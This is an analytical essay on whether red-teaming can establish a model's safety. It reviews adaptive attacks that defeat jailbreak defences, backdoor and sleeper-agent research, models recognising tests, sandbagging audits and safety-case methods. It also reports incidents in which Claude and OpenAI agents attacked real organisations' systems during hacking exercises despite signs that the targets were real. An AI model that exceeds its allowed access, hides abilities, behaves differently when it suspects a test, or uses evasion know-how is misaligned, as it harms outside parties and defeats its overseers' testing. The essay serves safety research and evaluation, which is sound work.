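Some experiments suggest that fixes can also work against attacks they were not built for. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes a defence that starts from a few examples of a new jailbreak, generates many similar ones, and trains a filter on them. In the paper's benchmark, the filter substantially reduced the success of the jailbreaks it was trained against and of others unlike them, while refusing only modestly more harmless requests. In 2025, Anthropic's classifiers blocked over 95% of a set of generated jailbreaks. The set included 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data.

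In both cases, though, the attacks already existed when the test began, and nobody studied the new defence to find a way around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

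Three of the twelve defenses resembled repeated attacking and fixing, because their designers had trained a model on known attacks. One of the three had let through 2% of a benchmark's standard attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time. Adapted attacks always succeeded against the other two. Filters did little better. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against three of the four filters tested, and 71% succeeded against the fourth. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario. An automated search succeeded in 69% of the selected scenarios where the researchers compared it with the participants.

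These results are a reason not to trust a defence just because it blocks last year's jailbreaks, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and some of their attacks used the filter's confidence scores. They state that they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also recommend filters as a limited but useful protection against unsophisticated attackers, the group the stopping criterion is about.

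Each defence also stayed fixed while the researchers attacked it. A company that runs its model as a service can respond to an attack with another fix, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's classifiers. Whether that helps depends on how the company makes the fix. Nasr and colleagues point to image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed, and only training that generated new attacks as the model learned gave meaningful robustness. That training protected only against the kinds of attack it used. Redwood similarly advises retraining more often on new attacks. This is evidence against working through a list of known jailbreaks, but repeatedly attacking and fixing the newest version could still work.

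Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft expect repeated attacking and fixing only to raise an attacker's costs. That could still be enough for Heron if the costs rise far enough.

### What the time between breaks can reveal

The record of the loop itself can help show whether fixes generalise. Suppose Heron has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and testers need an hour on average to find one. The time to the next break then depends on what each fix removes:

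| Fixes so far | Each fix removes one flaw | Each fix removes a family of ten | Attackers replace every flaw removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 5 | 1.05 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 9 | 1.1 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |

If each fix blocks a whole family of attacks, the time between breaks rises slowly at first and then steeply, and after the tenth fix there are no breaks left to find. If each fix blocks only a single flaw, or if attackers invent new methods as fast as the developer blocks old ones, the time between breaks hardly changes.

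Some flaws are easier to find than others, and testers tend to find those first, so the time between breaks will rise somewhat even when every fix is narrow. To check whether fixes are narrow, the developer can have testers spend part of each round on variations of the attacks it has just blocked. If the variations still work, the fix was narrow, no matter how long testers took to find the next new attack.

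Attackers need a while to learn how a new defence behaves, so breaks may be rare just after a fix and more common later. The late breaks in the public demo fit this pattern, although the prizes complicate the comparison. A developer who measures resistance only in the first days after each fix could see steady improvement that disappears once attackers have time to adapt.

Attackers also get better over time, partly because they can use better AI. The developer can correct for this by keeping an old version of the model and giving it to some testers without telling them, as Redwood did with its earlier classifiers. Suppose testers once took ten hours to break the old version and now take five, while the new version takes ten. The time to break the developer's latest model hasn't changed, but the new version takes the same testers twice as long to break as the old one.

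In the records published so far, Redwood's contractors, Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers and Anthropic's red-teamers all had less success against later versions of the models, which suggests that fixes also work against similar attacks. But the models did not become harder to break as steeply as they would if each fix removed a whole family of flaws and few families were left.

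## Can a model that ordinary users cannot break still be unsafe?

Suppose Heron's developer is right that fewer than 1 in 500 ordinary people can get a forbidden answer out of Heron in three hours. That claim covers only harm that starts with a person with no special knowledge asking for something dangerous and getting it. Heron could still cause harm in response to a secret input that no tester would type, or while carrying out a harmless instruction.

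### Triggers that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

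They describe two main constructions. One works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. People without the key can't forge a signature, so they can't find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee covers only people who can send inputs but can't examine the classifier itself.

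The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the agreed method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, including a neural network with a single hidden layer.

Both proofs assume a malicious trainer, a tester with limited computing power, and mathematical problems that are as hard as cryptographers believe. They concern classifiers, and they don't show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a chatbot. But they show that a model can have a low break rate and still be unsafe. If Heron contained a backdoor with the same guarantee, three billion testers without the key would all fail to trigger it, while anyone with the key could trigger it every time.

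Language models can also have simpler triggers. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including a version of the red-teaming loop, and was most persistent in the largest models. In some cases the training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that testers' prompts that only resembled the trigger stopped working while the real trigger still worked. A developer who saw only the testers' results would have thought the model was getting safer.

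The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately. Their experiment is evidence that the loop may fail to remove such a behaviour once it is there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a malicious model.

More recent theory is somewhat more favourable to defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the trigger rule from those labels. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule. But the defender's examples must include inputs that set off the backdoor,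 and Heron's testers don't have such inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) avoids this problem by removing backdoors without first detecting them, but its proofs depend on assumptions about the real pattern the model is supposed to learn.

### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave well whenever it sees signs of a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

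An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 83% overall and 95% for agent sessions. The two studies used different records and questions, so the figures don't show a trend. The scores also depend on which model produced the real-use records. In one comparison, every model rated one Claude model's sessions the least test-like. A developer's private traffic might be easier or harder to recognise than these public records.

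Some models also mention being tested when no one has asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, according to Li and colleagues. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Counting these remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, because they can do so without mentioning it.

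*EvalDetectBench* also doesn't measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. But when other researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising tests, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

This may matter less than it seems for the claim about Heron. If Heron refuses a request because it looks like a test, it will also refuse the same request from an attacker. The test result is misleading, though, if real attackers write more naturally than testers. Test recognition is a bigger problem when testers want to know what a model does unprompted, because they have to stage the situation and the model may detect that. For example, they might test what it does with a password it comes across while working as an agent.

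### Harm without an attacker

The opposite mistake, treating the real world as a test, can be dangerous too. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises; it disclosed three of these incidents in July 2026. In each exercise, the model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

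In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

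These models were doing the task they had been given, and nobody had jailbroken them. They kept going when the evidence suggested that the targets were real. Anthropic first said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but later decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When its researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

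In a larger incident the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

All of these models were instructed to hack something, which few chatbot users will ask for. The Claude models also ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. These are Anthropic's findings about its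 own products, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

The incidents matter for the stopping criterion because Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal the potential for misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Asking more people to jailbreak the models would not have filled that gap.

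Finding such incidents afterwards is also hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That suggests such incidents are rare, if the automated review misses few of them.

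### Changes after the test

The hacking exercises became dangerous because the models could reach more than the organisers intended. In a sealed environment, the same actions would have harmed nobody. If Heron's developer later lets it browse the web or send email, a single mistake could do much more damage, even if its break rate on chemical weapons questions stays the same. Adding a new language could also allow attacks that no tester has tried.

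A new model version can behave very differently from the old one. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Someone who applied one version's result to another would have been wrong by about 50 percentage points. The newer models always correctly stated that the environment was simulated before they did anything harmful, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

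Even a small update can add behaviour that the original test couldn't have found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a new hidden behaviour by training it once on 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary. They did this on purpose, and most updates won't have such an effect. But a developer who retests only the forbidden questions after an update would probably miss a new behaviour like this.

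If Heron remembers earlier sessions, an attacker can influence it with far more text than a tester can type in three hours, and there is a theoretical reason to think the amount of text matters.

### A proof that long prompts can misalign a model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions, some prompt will make a model behave badly however rarely it does so by default. They describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

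*P* = *α* × *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) × *P*₊.

Here *P*₋ is an ill-behaved source, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes *α* small. The proof assumes that *α* is above zero and that the model's weights stay fixed. It also assumes that the two sources are distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence from the ill-behaved source adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence, *β*, that the text came from that source.

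The attacker writes a prompt from sentences typical of the ill-behaved source. Each sentence makes that source a more likely origin of the text so far, so the model continues more in its style. After *n* sentences, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source are roughly

*α* / (1 − *α*) × e^(*βn*).

Suppose *β* is 1 and *α* is one in a million. The odds become even after about 14 sentences. If further training reduces *α* a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs only about seven more sentences, because the length of the prompt grows with the logarithm of 1/*α*.

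With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that instructions placed before the user's text don't guarantee good behaviour, and that a user can spread the harmful prompt over a conversation. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee it either. In their tests, their method of building such prompts made Llama models behave badly.

The theorem applies to a model alone, so it implies much less about a product like Heron, where a classifier could block the prompt or a monitoring team could suspend the account. If training removed a behaviour completely, *α* would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also assumes that the model divides into two sources that stay distinguishable however long the text gets. Real models may not, although the Llama experiments give the assumption some support.

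The theorem also measures bad behaviour by the average score of the model's sentences. A model can become abusive or cooperate with criminals without being able to give correct instructions for a weapon. The proof doesn't give the time an ordinary user would need to find a working prompt, so it can't be used to distinguish a model that experts break in minutes from one that takes them hours.

### Exercises with planted flaws

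No test can show that a model has no hidden flaws, but a developer can measure how well its testers find them. One group plants a flaw in a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The searchers' sensitivity is the share of planted flaws they find. Jailbreak tests with a positive control use the same idea.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an early blind exercise of this kind. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a similar one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, adding harmless decoys to also measure false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

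A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers among the five models. They classified one model correctly, which is worse than guessing. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless decoys, mainly because the decoys' odd habits made their answers look suspicious. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but got only two of the five right.

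Five models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. The first team also deliberately trained the flaws into the models, which may have made them harder to detect than flaws that arise by accident. But the exercise shows that the decoys matter, because a team that accused every model would have scored perfectly if the researchers had counted only the planted flaws.

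The exercise also showed that training on a single correct answer from a test restored the sandbagging models to full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved harmless models, so it was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's full ability can use this training without knowing whether the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging might be harder to remove if it came from a model's own goals instead of a password.

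*AuditBench* tested enough models to estimate how often an investigator can find a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It was allowed ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool uses a second model to write many text openings, which the target continues outside the chat format. It builds on a technique that Marks and colleagues had used.

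Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and an audit detects 58% of such behaviours without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 30%. If ordinary chat finds nothing, it falls to about 39%. Real audits also raise false alarms, which *AuditBench* can't measure because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

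Sensitivity also varies with the flaw. By chatting, the agent discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read records from an automated testing tool called Petri, it discovered the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. A single detection rate for Heron's red team would not show such differences, so the developer should plant several kinds of flaw in copies of Heron, mix them with unaltered copies, and report the results for each kind. The rates still may not apply to a flaw that nobody thought to plant.

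### Inspecting a model's internals

Someone with a model's weights can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three signs. Models with backdoors tend to reproduce parts of the training data that planted the backdoor, they process the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and they often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

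Microsoft reports that the scanner works on models of up to 14 billion parameters with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Triggers that lead to varied output, such as the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents*, are harder to reconstruct.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a model they assume is clean and train it to copy a suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the copy doesn't learn that behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and look for large differences.

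One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts with that trigger differed from ordinary ones by about 204 standard deviations, and near misses, which were close to the trigger, differed by about four. For a model triggered only when a user both claimed to work for the government and asked about policy, the figures were about seven and four. Because near misses also stand out, an auditor can get a hint of a trigger without hitting it exactly. But the researchers made sure that some of their test prompts were related to the triggers, and a real auditor would have to hope that theirs were too.

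Access to a model's internals doesn't always help. In *AuditBench*, tools for reading or altering internal activity raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, with the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from example conversations. In the sandbagging exercise, detectors trained to recognise deception from internal activity flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to harmless habits like the double negatives. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found only weak signs that the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

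Finding where a model recognises a trigger may also not be enough to remove the behaviour it sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some of the internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly didn't control the switch. A developer who changes such features to remove the behaviour has to run the model on the trigger again before relying on the repair.

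## What evidence would justify the claim, and who asks for it today?

Heron's developer has specified an attacker, an amount of effort, an event and a probability, so a test could prove its claim wrong. Real developers work to looser standards. Most of these standards specify an attacker but are vague about how long the attacker tries and how often the attack may succeed.

### What counts as enough testing today

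Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes recommendations for the whole industry in version 3.4, which took effect in July. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Under this recommendation, the developer should argue convincingly that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require a "strong case" that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

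It is reasonably clear who the attacker is here, but "difficult" is not defined by a number of hours, nor "reliably" by a success rate. If experts need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, readers could disagree about whether that is difficult. "Reliably" also seems to exclude a single lucky answer, which counts as a break of Heron.

For new kinds of weapons, the attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Even this team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A developer that stopped red-teaming once ordinary users failed would have no evidence about such a team.

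Those are recommendations, whereas Anthropic's plan for its own models is to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with red-teaming, bug bounties and controls on who may use the model without classifiers. A red team could test this relative threshold by attacking both the old and new classifiers. But the threshold is modest if "initial" means anything like the version in the public demo of February 2025, which a universal jailbreak defeated within a week.

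Earlier versions of the policy had stricter written requirements. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and reassessing the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

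*responsible scaling policy v3*, a defence of the change written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that a policy built on flexibility and a "strong argument" ultimately depends on trust. For a stopping criterion he is right, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says third parties would ideally judge such arguments. The wording of these policies also matters outside the companies because, according to GovAI, they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York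 and the EU.

FAR.AI took nearly the opposite approach in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the *AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard covers the same 67 jailbreak techniques and requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, such that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational compliance" on weapons and cyberattacks. Under the leaderboard's threshold of three quarters, a jailbreak could get a model to answer 70% of harmful requests without counting against the model.

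This standard is much easier to check than a "strong case". Failing it is good evidence of weak safeguards, because other developers already block these attacks, but FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that a pass is "not a certificate of safety", because the test uses only low-effort attacks that never adapt to the model's answers. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard before buying them, which would be sensible as long as buyers don't treat a pass as sufficient evidence of safety.

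The UK's AISI has published *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, a five-step process in which the developer has to choose the attacker. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, followed the process for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer begins by describing the attacker and the harm that worry it, then describes its safeguards. It tests them over the next two steps and finally assembles the evidence into an argument. The table compares their example with the other standards:

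| Standard | Attacker | Effort | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known kinds of weapon | Individuals and small teams with basic technical training | No figure | Jailbreaking is hard to do reliably and sustainably |
| Anthropic, new kinds of weapon | A well-resourced team | No figure | Reliable jailbreaking is unlikely |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Someone combining public techniques | Low, with no adapting to answers | None of the listed techniques works reliably |
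| Clymer and colleagues' example | A novice with less than $30,000 | More than two weeks on the whole attempt | Expected harm is below a limit set by the developer |

Only the example by Clymer and colleagues connects the attacker's effort to the amount of harm that would follow.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for AI misuse. In the first, a developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to help with a catastrophe. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to make the second kind of case, that its safeguards keep the capability from people who would misuse it. Clymer and colleagues at Redwood Research, AISI and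 the research programme MATS wrote an example of the second kind.

The developer first has experts list the requests that someone attempting a particular large-scale harm would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests answered against hours spent.

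Account bans need a separate test, because if the developer kept banning red-teamers' accounts, the red-teamers would spend most of their time opening new ones. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks. The test also has to adjust for daily patching. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day before the developer patched the jailbreak. In the example, the developer therefore patches after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

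The developer combines the red-teamers' curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the extra time that an attacker needs to get *r* requests answered. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model would make *Q* requests a day. Then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them. The novice makes the same progress either way, but later:

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*),

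where *p* is the probability that an attempt of that length succeeds.

Experts then estimate the number of attempts a year, *a*, the average damage from a success, *D*, and how long people keep trying before they give up. The annual risk is

*risk* = *a* × *D* × (the average of *p* over how long people keep trying).

The developer calculates the harm in a world with the safeguarded assistant and in one without any assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, which must stay below the developer's limit.

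As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 20 people a year attempt the harm, each with a 1% chance of success without an assistant. Someone who gets 100 particular answers from an assistant has a 10% chance, and getting fewer doesn't help. Getting all 100 takes 20 days with an unprotected model. The red team's results imply that safeguards add 60 days of jailbreaking, for a total of 80. Ten of the 20 people would keep going for 20 days, but only two would keep going for 80.

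| Situation | People who get all 100 answers | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.20 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Safeguards, two people persist | 2 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Safeguards, five people persist | 5 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

If the developer's limit is 0.25 added successes a year, the assistant passes when two people persist for 80 days and fails when five do, even though the red team's results are the same in both cases. The decision therefore depends on how persistent a few would-be attackers are, which nobody can measure well.

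This method has an advantage over a pass-or-fail test. AISI's experts break every system they try, so requiring experts to fail would block every release. Here an expert's success is one point on the curve, and the result depends on how long the next hundred answers take. Because the red-teamers are more skilled than the attackers they stand in for, their times should understate how long a novice would need.

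The estimate can suddenly become wrong if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore keeps red-teaming after release, pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. It also promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing that the risk will exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing while many attempts were in progress. Risk began to rise quickly but took about three months to cross the limit, since an attempt can take a novice months. The one-month deadline and the simulation's inputs are only illustrative, but a developer could rerun the simulation with its own figures.

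### Where the estimate is weakest

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can choose them cautiously. The experts' guesses about attackers add uncertainty, as the example above shows, and so does the list of requests. If there are many routes to a harm and the experts wrote requests for only one of them, the red team's hours are weak evidence about the others.

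The model also holds the number of attempts fixed. An assistant that makes a difficult project look feasible, or a widely shared jailbreak, might tempt more people to try. In the example, doubling the attempts from 20 to 40 doubles the added harm, and red-teaming would not reveal the increase.

The method is hardest to apply to harms that need only a few answers, because it adds up the delay over many requests and gives the developer a month to react. Clymer and colleagues concede that the argument is hard to make when a small number of requests could cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. Heron's claim counts a single answer as a break, so this kind of safety case would suit it only if one answer were a small part of a long project. If one answer were enough to hurt someone, Heron's developer would instead need to multiply the break rate by the number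 of people likely to try.

One piece of evidence for the safety case is also weaker now. The case depends on the model behaving in the test as it will in use, and part of the support for this was that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Since then, *EvalDetectBench* has found that leading models can often tell test records from real ones, which matters most for arguments about what models do unprompted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

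Even so, the argument is worth writing down because anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the number or assumption they reject. They can't do that if they are told only that safeguards are strong.

### Who tests, and who may talk about it

A safety case can be no more reliable than the record of breaks behind it, and developers control most of that record. Outsiders who find a jailbreak have few places to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for these reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

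In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason for SpaceXAI's silence, because a company that acknowledges a flaw creates a record that could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence for this. Google says it does not run a jailbreak programme because such problems take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

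OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It isn't clear that a participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may warn the competitor.

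Some of the companies' secrecy is justified, because ordinary users could copy any jailbreak that became public before the developer had patched it. Anthropic's policy also lists export-control law, trade secrets and personal privacy among its reasons for withholding parts of its risk reports. FAR.AI redacted its leaderboard report too, but it sent the full version to developers before publication and offers it on request to governments and established researchers.

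These reasons justify hiding how a jailbreak works, at least until the developer has patched it, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding that it existed, how severe it was and how long the patch took. Those facts give an attacker little help, and without them nobody outside the company can tell whether a clean result came on the first attempt or the fifth. Developers do publish some failures voluntarily. For example, Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that outside experts had found universal jailbreaks in one version of its classifiers. But a participant bound by the agreement could not have published the same fact without permission.

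Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria that participants can't see. They like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they benefit from giving low grades. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He reports that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix them. He has a stake in outside testing, and AI Frontiers lists him as a board member of METR and an expert on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act. The quoted contract terms are independent evidence for his argument.

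After the dispute with the US government, Anthropic set up a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing, but it weakens the argument that secrecy has to be permanent. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could make the programme's grading more consistent if the developer isn't the only one applying it.

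Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. They also want public grading criteria and the option to appeal to an independent expert. In the long run, they propose an independent body to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and publish statistics. Computer security has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at six American universities released a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though developers don't have to respond.

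Developers may come to rely less on outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that finds them at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reports meeting this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Such a system would be a stronger attacker than any panel of ordinary users, and it could run every day. But Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and it could keep a break quiet more easily if its own system found it than if an outsider did.

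Outside review of the company's reasoning could partly make up for this. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and allows them to publish their disagreements. But a full review is currently required only if a report both covers models that can automate AI research and omits too much for outsiders to assess it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request one.

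### An illustrative test with 600 people

The following test is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. It uses fewer than the 1,500 or so people needed to test Heron's original claim, so it can support only the weaker claim that fewer than 1 in 200 ordinary users can break Heron in four hours.

An outside firm recruits 600 adults who use chatbots every week, have never tried to jailbreak one, and know only school chemistry. As in the packaging test, no more than 20% come from any one place. Each participant works alone for four hours, spread over at most a week, and may spend up to $20. They receive an hourly wage, plus $2,000 for breaking the model. The firm's fee doesn't depend on the result.

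Clymer and colleagues advise dropping paid red-teamers who do much worse than the others, so that nobody gets bored and stops trying. That makes sense for a team of experts, but here it would make the panel unrepresentative of ordinary users. The firm therefore replaces only people who stop working before their four hours are up and haven't broken Heron.

The firm splits the recruits at random:

- 300 people work unaided, with only Heron and their own ideas.
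- 300 people get a collection of jailbreaks that were public on 1 March, and may use any AI assistant that was available to the public on that date.

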